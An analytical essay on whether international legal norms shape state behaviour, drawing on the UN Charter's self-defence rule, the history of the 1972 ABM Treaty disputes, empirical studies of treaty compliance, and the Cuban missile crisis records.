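Hurd argues that looking only at what states lose by bending rules misses how the ban on war helps powerful states. In his view, the Charter sorts wars by their purpose rather than outlawing war, and gives wars of self-defence a legal standing they did not have before. Governments once justified wars by citing unpaid debts or dynastic claims, but now nearly all of them cite self-defence. A leader who can plausibly claim self-defence gains legitimacy, which makes war easier to choose.

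States have widened the right of self-defence. In 1945 the American delegation deliberately left any right to strike first out of the UN Charter, but the United States and some of its allies now consider such strikes lawful if a threat is imminent. States also claim self-defence after the danger has passed, as the United States did when it bombed Libya in 1986, about ten days after a bomb killed people in a Berlin disco. States claim it against armed groups as well as governments, and to protect interests far from home. Lawyers interpret the Charter partly by what states have done under it, and the practice of the strongest states counts most, so the law moves towards what those states want.

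Hurd concludes that the ban has become "law that cannot be broken". If self-defence means protecting a state's security, and the state largely decides what that requires, the state complies whenever it pursues its own interests. Hurd rejects counts of compliance as firmly as Howse and Teitel do, but for a less hopeful reason. A later article, *If I Had a Rocket Launcher*, extends the argument by describing the law of self-defence as a foundation for the American military's "forever war".

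The letters on Iran offer some support for this. The March 2026 letter relied on the one from June 2025 and mentioned another from February 2024, which had itself listed nine earlier ones. Each letter adds to the practice that the next can cite. Sophie Duroy, a lecturer at Essex Law School, finds a similar pattern in espionage (*When intelligence accountability backfires*). Liberal democracies moved from keeping quiet about their intelligence services to offering legal justifications as outsiders exposed more of what those services did. They used these justifications to reshape the law around the policies they preferred.

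Still, it goes too far to say that the law cannot be broken. Under the Vienna Convention, practice changes how a treaty should be read only if it shows that the parties agree. The Non-Aligned Movement reaffirmed as recently as January 2024 that an armed attack must occur before a state may use force in self-defence. Hurd accepts that a state can't make a war lawful just by saying so, and that the need for a legal justification makes some wars harder to fight. These include wars for profit, which no government now admits to.

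The permission to fight in self-defence is valuable only because war is otherwise banned. A great power in 1880 gained little from proving that its war was defensive, since few people thought it needed to. If American officials now benefit from calling a war self-defence, that is because some of their audience would otherwise object. So Hurd's argument does not show that states would fight less if the Charter had never banned war, though it gives good reason to think that some states benefit more than others. A government with capable lawyers and a large air force can make threats that pass as lawful, which improves its fallback in negotiations with a state that has neither.

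### When a government gives no legal reason

A government can avoid conceding anything by saying nothing about the law, which leaves other states no argument to quote back at it. They may still draw their own conclusions from its silence. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ suggested that a missing Article 51 report could be a sign that the state itself doubted it was acting in self-defence. India failed to send one in 2025 and does not seem to have suffered much for it.

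States also keep quiet when they give way. In July 2016 an international tribunal ruled that China had unlawfully prevented Filipinos from fishing at Scarborough Shoal in the South China Sea. China rejected the ruling, but that autumn it let the fishermen return, without citing any rule or saying that it was making an exception to its own claim. Stimmer classifies this as neglect. The Philippines got no Chinese statement that it could use later, and in subsequent years the Chinese coast guard drove Filipino boats away again.

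Duroy's findings suggest that a government's silence about a practice may do less harm to the rule than a public defense of it. A government that spies or kills in secret does not ask anyone to accept a new reading of the law. Once it defends the practice openly, others can challenge its argument, but they can also adopt it.

It is unclear whether governments now give legal reasons less often. In January 2026, days after American forces raided Caracas and seized Venezuela's president, President Trump told the *New York Times* that he did not need international law. The commentator Davit Khachatryan argues that American policy, from Venezuela to Iran, treats the ban on force as optional. Yet two months after Trump's remark, his ambassador sent the Iran letter, and the State Department then added its longer defence. Review of Democracy's *The Difficult Target* (2026), an interview with the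 legal scholar Martti Koskenniemi, says in its introduction that international law now seems almost omnipresent in public debate and that it has survived countless failures to stop wars.

Mexico's count suggests the same thing, but it covers only the occasions when states claimed self-defence. If states are using force more often, the number of unexplained attacks could also be rising, and nobody seems to have counted those. Even if someone did, cases like India's would be hard to classify.

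There is better evidence that governments still give legal reasons but stretch them further. Just Security judged that several of the 2025 cases pushed self-defence to its limits even on a generous interpretation. That would gradually make the letters less useful to everyone else. A government gives up very little by promising to use force only against imminent threats if an event in 1979 can make a threat imminent.

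## A treaty both sides bent: missile defence, 1972 to 2002

In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union both bent the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and some of the officials involved wrote down that they were doing so. Archives have released much of what officials on both sides said about the treaty in private. This gives historians more evidence than letters to the Security Council, which contain only the reasons governments choose to publish.

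### What the treaty limited

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system is meant to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. In 1972 it consisted of interceptor missiles, their launchers and guidance radars. If one country could stop most incoming missiles, its rival would have a reason to build more to get through. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) describes this link between defence and offence as the basis of the ABM Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on the same day as their first limits on offensive missiles.

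The treaty barred each country from defending its whole territory. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site per country. In Article V, both countries promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

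Article VI required any new early-warning radar to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards. Large radars take longer to build than anything else in an ABM system, so a country planning a nationwide defence would have to start with them, and its rival would have years to respond. George Shultz, President Reagan's secretary of state, called the restriction "a sort of insurance policy" in a 1988 meeting, according to a *Memorandum of Conversation* published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

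Cost explains much of this without reference to norms. The Soviet Union had planned 128 interceptors around Moscow but slowed construction in 1968 and had only 64 by 1970, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002). The Nixon administration wanted to defend Washington but gave up when Congress and the public objected, according to SRMSC, a website on the history of the American system. The United States completed its only site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and closed it within months. Like Russia's Kyoto target, the limits on interceptors largely matched what the two sides would have done anyway. The clauses on radars and space weapons were also easy to accept in 1972, but they caused most of the later trouble.

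### A radar facing the wrong way

In July 1983 an American spy satellite found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* recounts. It stood more than 450 miles from the Mongolian border, the nearest, and faced north-east across Soviet territory. American officials feared that it would direct a nationwide missile defence, and took their complaint to the consultative commission the treaty had set up for such questions.

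The Soviets replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space. Agreed Statement F, one of several notes attached to the treaty, did exempt large radars built for that purpose, but the Soviet account of this radar was false. Vitaly Katayev, an arms control specialist on the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee, acknowledged in an internal note of December 1986 that the radar contradicted Article VI because it faced inwards to cover a north-eastern missile threat (Katayev 1986). He added that the Americans had received "numerous explanations" about space and disputed them.

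The American fear was probably exaggerated too. According to Arms Control Wonk (2019), the Soviets eventually admitted that it was an early-warning radar and that they had put it there because doing so was convenient and saved money.

The treaty did not stop the Soviet Union from building a radar it needed where it was cheaper to build, which fits explanations of state behaviour based on power and cost. The treaty mattered more after the discovery, because Article VI gave the United States grounds to demand that the Soviets tear the radar down. Without that article, an unfinished early-warning radar in Siberia would have interested few people besides intelligence analysts. *Krasnoyarsk radar*, an April 1985 Christian Science Monitor article, suggested that the Soviets might stop work shortly before completion and use the radar as a bargaining chip, which is close to what they did.

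### Two readings of Article V

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences against ballistic missiles, some of them based in space. The White House told officials to emphasise that the research was "wholly compatible" with the ABM Treaty. In 1985 officials looked for the treaty's exact limits. The national security adviser, Robert McFarlane (1985), told Reagan in *Meeting with the National Security Planning Group* that a new interpretation "came to light" during that search. McFarlane had already announced the interpretation on television on 6 October, saying that the treaty "approved and authorized" the testing and development of defences based on new physical concepts.

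The argument was about weapons such as lasers, which might one day replace interceptor missiles. The treaty's negotiators had dealt with these weapons in Agreed Statement D, describing them as systems based on "other physical principles".

| Text | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Article II defines an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars | These were the parts in use in 1972, and anything that later does the same job also counts | The definition covers only parts of the kinds known in 1972 |
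| Article V bans developing, testing or deploying systems in space | The ban includes lasers and other new devices | The ban does not reach new devices |
| Agreed Statement D says the sides will discuss limits if systems based on other physical principles are "created" | It concerns fixed systems on land, the only kind that Article V allows anyone to develop | It lets either side create and test new devices anywhere, and restricts only deployment |

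Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty and now advised Reagan on arms control, set out both cases the day after McFarlane's broadcast. In *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, he acknowledged that the Americans had asked for strict controls on futuristic systems in 1972 and that the Soviets had resisted, agreeing only reluctantly to limit deployment. The Soviets did not consider themselves bound by anything they had not accepted in writing. Supporters of the broad reading asked why the United States should be bound by a restriction the Soviets had never accepted, and argued that Agreed Statement D would be largely unnecessary if Article V already covered new devices.

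Defenders of the narrow reading relied on the purpose of the articles taken together, and on what American officials had said since 1972. Until that week, the administration had told Congress and American allies that Article V covered new technologies. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary in 1972, had told the Senate the same thing before it approved the treaty.

Nitze also saw that the broad reading could weaken the American complaint about Krasnoyarsk. The United States called the radar a violation because it read Agreed Statement F in light of the whole treaty, while the Soviets relied on the statement's wording alone. If American lawyers now relied on the wording of Agreed Statement D alone, they would have trouble objecting when the Soviets did the same with F.

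Many European members of NATO quickly opposed the new reading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in 1972, complained that the reading would gut the treaty. On 11 October Reagan signed a directive, the White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985), which called a broader interpretation "fully justified" but kept SDI within the narrow one. Shultz announced the decision to the allies three days later.

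In his directive, Reagan admitted that this restraint had somewhat delayed SDI and made it more expensive, and he contrasted "our clear and principled restraint" with the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. That made the narrow reading harder to abandon, because the United States was now using its own good behaviour as an argument against the radar. This looks like the start of rhetorical entrapment, though in 1985 it constrained the administration little. Nitze had pointed out that the narrow reading allowed the entire planned five-year, $26 billion programme, even if Congress funded it in full. Self-interest alone could therefore explain Reagan's decision, since he was giving the allies something he didn't yet need.

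### One word at Reykjavik

A year later, on 11 and 12 October 1986, Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Reykjavik. Both sides started from the ABM Treaty. The Office of the Historian's *Additional Guidance for Defense and Space Negotiating Group* (1986) reproduces their final drafts, in which they agreed not to withdraw from the treaty for ten years, to observe it strictly and to halve their strategic offensive arms within five years. The Soviet text also banned the testing of missile defences in space "except research and testing conducted in laboratories", while the American text allowed whatever research, development and testing the treaty permitted.

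The word "laboratory" doesn't appear in the treaty. Gorbachev presented his text as strict observance, but it would have tightened the rules. Five weeks before the summit, the United States had carried out Delta 180, an interception in orbit that it considered lawful even under the narrow reading. Both sides stretched the treaty, the Soviets to forbid more and the Americans to allow more, and each described its demand as loyalty to the treaty.

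Ambiguous wording often helps negotiators close a deal, but the ambiguity in the American text made this one harder to close. Gorbachev asked whether the Americans had left out laboratory testing on purpose, and Reagan confirmed that they had. Gorbachev replied that one side could then test anywhere "while pretending it is not violating the ABM Treaty". Gorbachev's question appears in both the Soviet transcript, published by the National Security Archive, and the American one, the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* (1986).

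Before October 1985, a promise to do only what the treaty permitted would probably have reassured the Soviets more, because both countries had followed the narrow reading until then. The United States had not yet run any tests that only the broad reading allowed, but that reading had already made American promises to obey the treaty less useful in negotiations.

Both leaders also worried about their audiences at home. Reagan had promised Americans not to give up SDI. Gorbachev feared being called a dummy in Moscow for accepting missile cuts while the Americans tested weapons in space. Reagan pleaded with Gorbachev not to let the talks fail over "one word", but Gorbachev answered that it was a matter of principle. They had just talked about eliminating all nuclear weapons, but they left without an agreement.

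Reagan wanted to test defences in space and Gorbachev wanted to prevent it, so they would have clashed over any text. Talking points that White House staff circulated two days later, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, emphasised American power, crediting SDI with bringing the Soviets back to the table. Neither explanation relies much on law, but the treaty supplied the starting text and the ten-year promise not to use the existing right to withdraw. It also turned a dispute about the future of nuclear strategy into one about where scientists could test. It might have worked as a focal point if the two sides had still agreed on what it meant.

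### Tests that had to miss

The US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wanted to adopt the broad reading in practice. At a meeting on 3 February 1987, he complained that under the narrow reading Delta 181, a planned test in space, could aim only for a near miss, which he called "a silly way to test" (Office of the Historian, *Minutes of a Meeting*, 1987). A week later he said that the government had first designed Delta 181 to hit its target and then "redesigned [it] to miss" (Office of the Historian, *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*).

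Reagan was impatient as well. "Why should we go to Congress, just do it?" he asked. The new national security adviser, Frank Carlucci, replied that Congress could cut SDI's funding if the administration surprised it. Shultz supported the broad reading but wanted time to prepare the case, partly because Laird's words to the Senate in 1972 were awkward to explain. He also noted that the current funding law already limited the programme to the narrow reading.

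Senator Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, was by then reviewing the negotiating record himself. In March he reported that the Senate had understood "beyond a reasonable doubt" that it was approving a ban on developing such systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*. He accused Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, of omitting key testimony. Sofaer still defended the broad reading, but conceded in a further study that some Nixon officials had implied the narrow one before ratification, according to the same paper's *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*.

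In September the Senate voted to bar advanced SDI tests in space unless Congress approved them first. The House had passed a similar provision, and Republicans promised that Reagan would veto it. In December he signed a compromise that limited spending to the tests in the Pentagon's plan of April 1987, all of which fitted the narrow reading.

Political power clearly mattered, since Democrats had won control of the Senate in November 1986 and many of them disliked SDI. They might have cut its budget even without the treaty. But the treaty let Nunn oppose particular tests without opposing missile defence, and earlier official testimony made that position hard to attack. Congress could also use the treaty to decide which tests to forbid.

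It is less certain that this slowed SDI. Weinberger thought the costs were high. The physicist Sidney Drell told Nitze in March 1987 that neither reading of the treaty would obstruct the necessary work for about a decade, because engineers first had to cut the interceptor's guidance package to roughly a tenth of its weight, and would do most of that work in the laboratory. Drell said tests of intermediate versions were meant to impress people in the Pentagon and Congress. When Nitze asked SDI's managers which tests they needed the broad reading for, they refused to discuss the details, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

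Delta 181 might have violated the treaty even under the broad reading, because its interceptor was a rocket and Article V covered rockets. The Pentagon argued that the interceptor used "other physical principles" because it found its target by infrared and ultraviolet light instead of radar. Nitze, in *Broad Interpretation*, objected that the United States had been developing an infrared-guided interceptor in 1972 and that nobody had then considered it exempt. He also thought common sense ruled out letting the Soviets escape the treaty's limits by changing the guidance on Moscow's interceptors. The treaty changed at least one experiment, if Weinberger's account is right, but there is little evidence that it delayed the programme as a whole.

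The restrictions may have made an agreement with the Soviets easier. At the Washington summit in December 1987, days after Reagan signed the compromise, he and Gorbachev told their negotiators to draft a commitment to observe the treaty "as signed in 1972" while conducting the research, development and testing it permitted. This was close to the American wording Gorbachev had refused at Reykjavik. By then he could count on Congress to enforce something like the Soviet interpretation, though he had decided earlier that year to stop holding up an agreement on medium-range missiles over SDI.

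### What the Soviets hoped to get for the radar

A few weeks before that summit, six senior Soviet officials had proposed mothballing the Krasnoyarsk radar if the Americans did the same with their radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain. Their paper, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive), also included a last resort. The Soviets would end the violation by dismantling the radar's equipment if both countries promised not to withdraw from the treaty for ten years.

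The countercharge about Thule and Fylingdales had some substance. The United States said it was only modernising radars that had existed in 1972, which the treaty allowed. Viktor Karpov, a Soviet negotiator, pointed out in September 1988 that none of the original radars was of the new, more powerful type. When the Soviets asked to inspect Thule, Shultz replied that "what you see is not as important as what we say". Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, offered to turn Krasnoyarsk into an international space research centre. Shultz would consider a research centre on the site only if the radar was removed.

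The treaty gave the United States a strong case against the Soviet radar. At the treaty's five-yearly review in August 1988, the American delegation declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood. It also warned that Washington might call the radar a "material breach", which would legally allow it to abandon the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Reagan had instructed the delegation to concentrate on Soviet violations and avoid an "article by article" discussion (Reagan Library, 2026), which would also have covered Article V.

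Reagan's advisers were divided over whether to declare a material breach, and he never declared one. In January 1989, two days before leaving office, he wrote in his diary that there was no time. But the possibility of a declaration worsened the Soviet fallback. If Moscow kept the radar, it risked losing both a new treaty on strategic arms and the existing treaty that restrained SDI.

In September 1989 Gorbachev promised President George H. W. Bush that he would take the radar down without conditions. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that for years "we have been fighting for the preservation" of the ABM Treaty, while a station "as big as an Egyptian pyramid" had "directly and openly violated" it (Los Angeles Times, 1989). The treaty had been the Soviets' main argument against SDI, and the Americans could easily reply by pointing to the radar. The Christian Science Monitor's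 *And in Moscow* observed that the admission removed one of Washington's justifications for its own missile defence plans.

The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reports that workers had begun dismantling the radar by May 1990. The two countries signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in July 1991. The Soviets got neither the ten-year promise nor the closure of the American radars.

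An explanation based on power probably accounts for when Gorbachev conceded. By 1989 the Soviet economy was in serious trouble, he needed an arms agreement, and he could give up an unfinished radar with little loss. But power doesn't explain why one radar had obstructed talks on thousands of nuclear warheads. Article VI gave the radar its value as a bargaining counter, but also made it awkward to trade, since the United States could refuse to offer anything in return for what it said the Soviets were already obliged to do.

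### Back to the narrow reading, then out

In July 1993 the Clinton administration told the Senate that it considered the narrow reading correct. It gave up little by doing so. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and the government had scaled back its plans for weapons in space and was more interested in stopping short-range missiles like those Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. Cost and technology seem enough to explain this change, although eight years of opposition from Congress had also left the broad reading with few defenders.

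The administration then opened talks with Russia on how to distinguish permitted defences against shorter-range missiles from restricted ABM systems. In 1997 the two sides agreed on limits, including one on the speed of target missiles in tests. Ten years earlier, Shultz's department had suggested numerical thresholds for new SDI devices, but Kenneth Adelman, the head of the US arms control agency, had called that approach "a swamp". Clinton never submitted the 1997 agreements to the Senate, where many Republicans wanted to abandon the treaty.

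Russia meanwhile revived the old dispute when an American-built radar began operating at Vardø in northern Norway. A Russian general told The Moscow Times that this was "especially outrageous" because Washington had made Moscow abandon Krasnoyarsk. The argument had little visible effect. Russia was far weaker than the Soviet Union had been, and it had no leverage comparable to the arms agreement the United States had once threatened to withhold.

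President George W. Bush wanted interceptors in Alaska to protect the whole country from a small attack, such as one by North Korea. No interpretation of the treaty allowed them. They were rockets fired from the ground, so the exception for new physical principles did not apply, and even the broad reading did not allow either side to deploy a national defence. In October 2001 the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said the Pentagon had held back from tracking missile tests with a ship's radar because doing so might break the treaty. On 13 December Bush gave the six months' notice of withdrawal that Article XV required.

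Power accounts for most of this decision. The United States had the money, much of the technology and little to fear from Russia. President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but did not treat it as a threat. The day after it took effect, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, a further arms reduction treaty that had never entered into force. The ABM Treaty could not stop the United States from leaving, but it affected the order of events. The treaty expired on 13 June 2002, and two days later the Americans broke ground in Alaska for the first interceptor silos.

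## Telling a norm's effect from that of power and interest

Most episodes in the history of the ABM Treaty can be explained almost without reference to the treaty. Cost can explain why neither country built many interceptors, and a failing economy can explain why Gorbachev gave up the radar. The rest of the evidence has the same problem. States write and join rules that suit them, so a state that follows a rule might have acted the same way without it. States also give legal reasons for almost everything they do, so a legal reason is weak evidence that the law influenced them.

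Murphy (2014), in *Varieties of Effectiveness*, distinguishes between states complying with the law and the law inducing them to comply. Murphy warns that it is very hard to tell whether the law induces compliance, because nobody knows why states comply when they do. Several researchers have still tried to measure the law's influence, and most of their results are discouraging for anyone who thinks treaties matter.

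### Treaties that ask for little

In the early 1990s the Chayeses and other scholars reported that states mostly kept their treaties with little enforcement, and concluded that punishment was the wrong way to improve compliance. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* with an analogy to school orchestras. A school board member counts mistakes at concerts in her own district, which cut rehearsals, and in one that didn't, to find out whether the cuts hurt the music. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestra may have switched to easier pieces. In the same way, governments rarely spend years negotiating treaties they expect to break, so high compliance doesn't show that enforcement is unnecessary.

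Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties need more enforcement because they make cheating more profitable. To illustrate this, they imagine two countries that charge each other tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. Either could gain for one period by cheating, after which the other would bring back its old tariff for a while. Call the gain from cheating once G and the loss in each period of punishment L, and let δ be the value today of a dollar one period from now. A punishment lasting n periods then deters cheating only if

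G ≤ L(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

With δ at 0.95, as in their example, the sum in brackets is 1.85 for a two-period punishment and 19 for a permanent one. Sustaining a 5% tariff cut requires a two-period punishment. Deeper cuts raise the gain from cheating faster than the benefits of cooperating, so even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the relationship should hold wherever each side is tempted to cheat.

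Much of the record up to the late 1980s fits this argument. SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty, let the two superpowers increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%, roughly what they were already planning. Downs and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, formalized cuts polluters were already prepared to make. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was much more ambitious, and compliance was much worse. Japan broke it systematically, and two American aircraft carriers exceeded the limit by about 3,000 tons.

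There are exceptions, such as START, which cut strategic warheads by about 40% without enforcement provisions. But the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time, and Downs and colleagues doubt that its earlier behaviour is a fair guide to what it would have done without the treaty.

All this is a strong argument against inferring a rule's influence from compliance. It is a weaker argument against the claim about bargaining, because a rule that requires little of states when they sign it can matter a good deal later. The ABM Treaty's clause on radars became valuable to the United States only after the discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar, eleven years after signing, so a measure of depth taken at signing would miss the clause's later value.

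### Does signing change anything?

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined a promise with unusually good data. Governments that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty undertake not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. Beth Simmons had found in 2000 that accepting the article made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

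The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26% of the years observed, and non-signatories in 76%. But much of the change came in the run-up to signing, when the share of eventual signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. The IMF helped to produce this pattern, since it usually urged governments to remove their restrictions before inviting them to sign.

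Von Stein then built a statistical model that allowed for influences nobody can measure directly, such as how committed a government is to liberal economic policy. These accounted for 31% to 95% of the effect that a standard analysis attributed to signing. The remaining effect was a reduction of 13 percentage points for countries in their first year without restrictions, and almost nothing after that. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII works mainly as a screen, because governments that would not comply seldom sign. If so, the promise itself does little to make governments comply, though screening could still affect a bargain, since a lender who can tell which governments are reliable might offer them better terms.

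Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can do both. A government may sign because it intends to comply, and later resist an unexpected temptation because it has signed. It may also lift its restrictions early to be sure of keeping the promise, in which case the treaty causes some of the change before signing. They also found that von Stein's model gave unreliable estimates because it included a variable that could be positive only for countries that had already signed. They traced much of the gap between the two results to other choices, particularly how each analysis allowed for the time since a country's last restriction.

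For their own estimate, they paired signatories with non-signatories that had similar past restrictions and similar signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 43. Pairing cannot rule out differences that nobody measured, which was von Stein's original worry. So two careful analyses of largely the same data, on one article of one treaty, reached different results, with one finding little effect and the other a large one. The influence of vaguer norms is probably no easier to settle.

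### Two hundred and twenty-four studies

Steven Hoffman and colleagues went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified the effects of treaties, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Their review, published in 2022, found measurable progress towards treaties' aims in trade and finance, but none for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security.

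*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only design feature associated with better results in treaties outside trade and finance. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside those two fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

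The finding on enforcement is what Downs and colleagues would expect. The broader verdict is less certain because, as Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge, researchers have studied some treaties too little to detect an effect. Selection is also a problem. The review associates the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with an increase in child labour, which the treaty is unlikely to have caused. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may have signed it for the diplomatic rewards.

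Studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force, which looks more promising for Howse and Teitel. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiating and signing may influence governments more than legal force does. But the countries von Stein studied also complied best in the year they signed, because the IMF generally did not let a country accept Article VIII while it still had restrictions. A larger effect at signing could therefore come from either the signing process or the screening of countries beforehand.

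### Would a changed bargain show up?

A study would often miss a norm's effect. In the worked example, the rule moved 14 points from the stronger state to the weaker one but left the total at 100, so a study that averaged the two states' gains would find no effect. A study of the cotton dispute would probably measure American subsidies, which continued, and overlook the payments to Brazil.

Comparing members with non-members also understates a norm's effect if the norm influences both groups. The United States stayed out of the treaty on cluster munitions, but the Pentagon had its own deadline for making these weapons more reliable, which it dropped in 2017. Until then, the United States would have been a misleading example of how a country behaves without the norm.

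This defence can easily go too far. If compliance shows that a rule has influence, states that bend the rule concede that it applies, and violating it is a way of bargaining over its meaning, then nothing a state does can count against the claim. Meyer comes close to this position, and adds that some governments join treaties expecting to fall short, because they want the pressure to improve or to bind their successors. All of this surely happens, but anyone testing the claim has to say in advance which term of a deal the rule should change, and in which direction. The model of fallbacks does this when it predicts that weaker states have settled for less since WTO appeals stopped working. A comparison of the settlements that found no difference would be evidence against it.

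Eric Posner made a related complaint in his reply to Howse and Teitel. He accepted their advice to look beyond compliance, but thought the scholars they criticised already knew this and had never claimed that only compliance mattered. He seems to be right about this, since Downs and colleagues had criticised the counting of compliance fourteen years earlier, though they objected that it made international law look more effective than it was.

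Posner also defended compliance as a legitimate subject of study and said that research on the law's real effects was in its "infancy". In *Posner's Missing Concept of Law*, Howse and Teitel agree with both points and add that existing studies rarely take adequate account of effects beyond compliance. The criticism is fair, but it leaves Howse and Teitel's own claim supported largely by examples.

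### Four tests that a norm could fail

Better tests would examine how states reached a deal and what terms they agreed to. Each of the following tests could yield evidence against the norm's influence.

| Test | Evidence for the norm | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare successive drafts | A state narrows its demand after others cite a rule, while threats and offers stay the same | Demands change only when somebody makes a threat or an offer |
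| Read internal records | Officials drop or reshape an option on legal grounds before they have made their choice | Officials choose first and then ask their lawyers for a case |
| Compare similar disputes with clear and unclear law | Where the law is clear, the side with the better claim gets better terms than its power would predict | Terms follow power equally closely in both |
| See what states pay to change words | A government gives up something it values for a different phrase | Governments accept whatever wording is on offer |

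The American demand for an exemption from the International Criminal Court does fairly well on the first test, since the United States narrowed it after other governments cited the court's statute, even though American power had not declined. However, governments often ask for more than they expect to get, so a researcher would need to see Washington's internal instructions to its negotiators to know whether the first demand was serious.

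Huth and colleagues apply the third test in their studies of territorial disputes, and the norm passes, although long possession may explain some of the result. Survey experiments avoid this problem because who hears about the law is random, but they test citizens, not governments.

Leaders sometimes give up other gains over the wording of a text. At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev gave up an agreement to halve their strategic arms over the word "laboratory", which neither would have done if he thought the wording made no difference. But such a dispute is evidence only of the effect governments expect a text to have, and they can be wrong. Sidney Drell's advice to Nitze suggests that Reagan, at least, was defending tests that SDI would not need for years.

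### Why a "quarantine"? The records of October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is a good case for the second test because officials kept detailed notes. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy's advisers argued in secret for about a week, mainly over whether to bomb the missile sites or stop Soviet ships from bringing in more weapons. Kennedy chose to stop the ships and called the operation a quarantine. The Chayeses later counted legal advice among the reasons for this choice, but Abram Chayes had been the State Department's legal adviser at the time, so their account is worth checking against the records.

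Government lawyers had been studying whether the United States could lawfully act against Cuba long before anyone found missiles there. In January 1961, five days after President Kennedy took office, Assistant Attorney General Robert Kramer sent Attorney General Robert Kennedy an opinion on whether "a case may be made for a blockade of Cuba". Another opinion, in August 1962, considered what the United States could lawfully do if the Soviets built missile bases there. The government seems to have been collecting justifications more than asking what the law allowed.

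The Office of Legal Counsel's memorandum of 19 October, *Legal and Practical Consequences of a Blockade of Cuba* (1962), is better evidence for the law's influence. It called self-defence a "difficult" argument, because the UN Charter refers to an armed attack and there had not been one. It described an easier argument, that the United States was acting in an emergency on behalf of the Organization of American States (OAS), which could approve the action afterwards. That argument would be hard to maintain for an assault on Cuba but easier for a blockade, which the United States could call off if the OAS refused. So the legal analysis favoured a blockade over an assault. But the memorandum has no signature or addressee, and nothing in it shows that anyone who made the decision read it.

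The president's advisers met the same day. Leonard Meeker, the State Department's deputy legal adviser, took the notes published as Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962). According to these, the deputy attorney general, Nicholas Katzenbach, said that self-defence would justify military action. Meeker did not think the situation in Cuba amounted to an armed attack. He thought a "defensive quarantine" would be lawful if two-thirds of the American republics voted for it under the Rio Treaty, the region's defence pact. Edwin Martin, the assistant secretary of state for the region, expected 14 votes immediately and perhaps 18 or 19 within a day.

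The advisers who wanted an air strike were not deterred. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, said that self-defence was entirely sufficient and that he could not accept a requirement for OAS approval. The national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, objected to a blockade because it would not remove the missiles.

The notes also don't suggest that legal advice first drew the others to a blockade. One participant recalled that those who met with the president the night before had tentatively settled on one, though the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said he had not agreed. The State Department's document list *October 1962* also includes a 19 October memorandum in which the CIA director reported a probable decision for a limited blockade.

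Supporters of the blockade argued mostly from danger and morality. Robert Kennedy said that an air strike would be very difficult for the president "with all the memory of Pearl Harbor", and that it would kill thousands of Cubans and many Russians without warning. He wanted to leave the Soviets room to pull back. The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, wanted a pause in which both sides could look for a solution. By late afternoon the defence secretary and the military representatives were saying that the United States could still bomb the sites if the blockade failed, which made it easier to start with one. Strictly speaking, the law fails this test on the main choice, because nobody in the notes gave up the air strike on the grounds that it was illegal, and the group had only postponed it.

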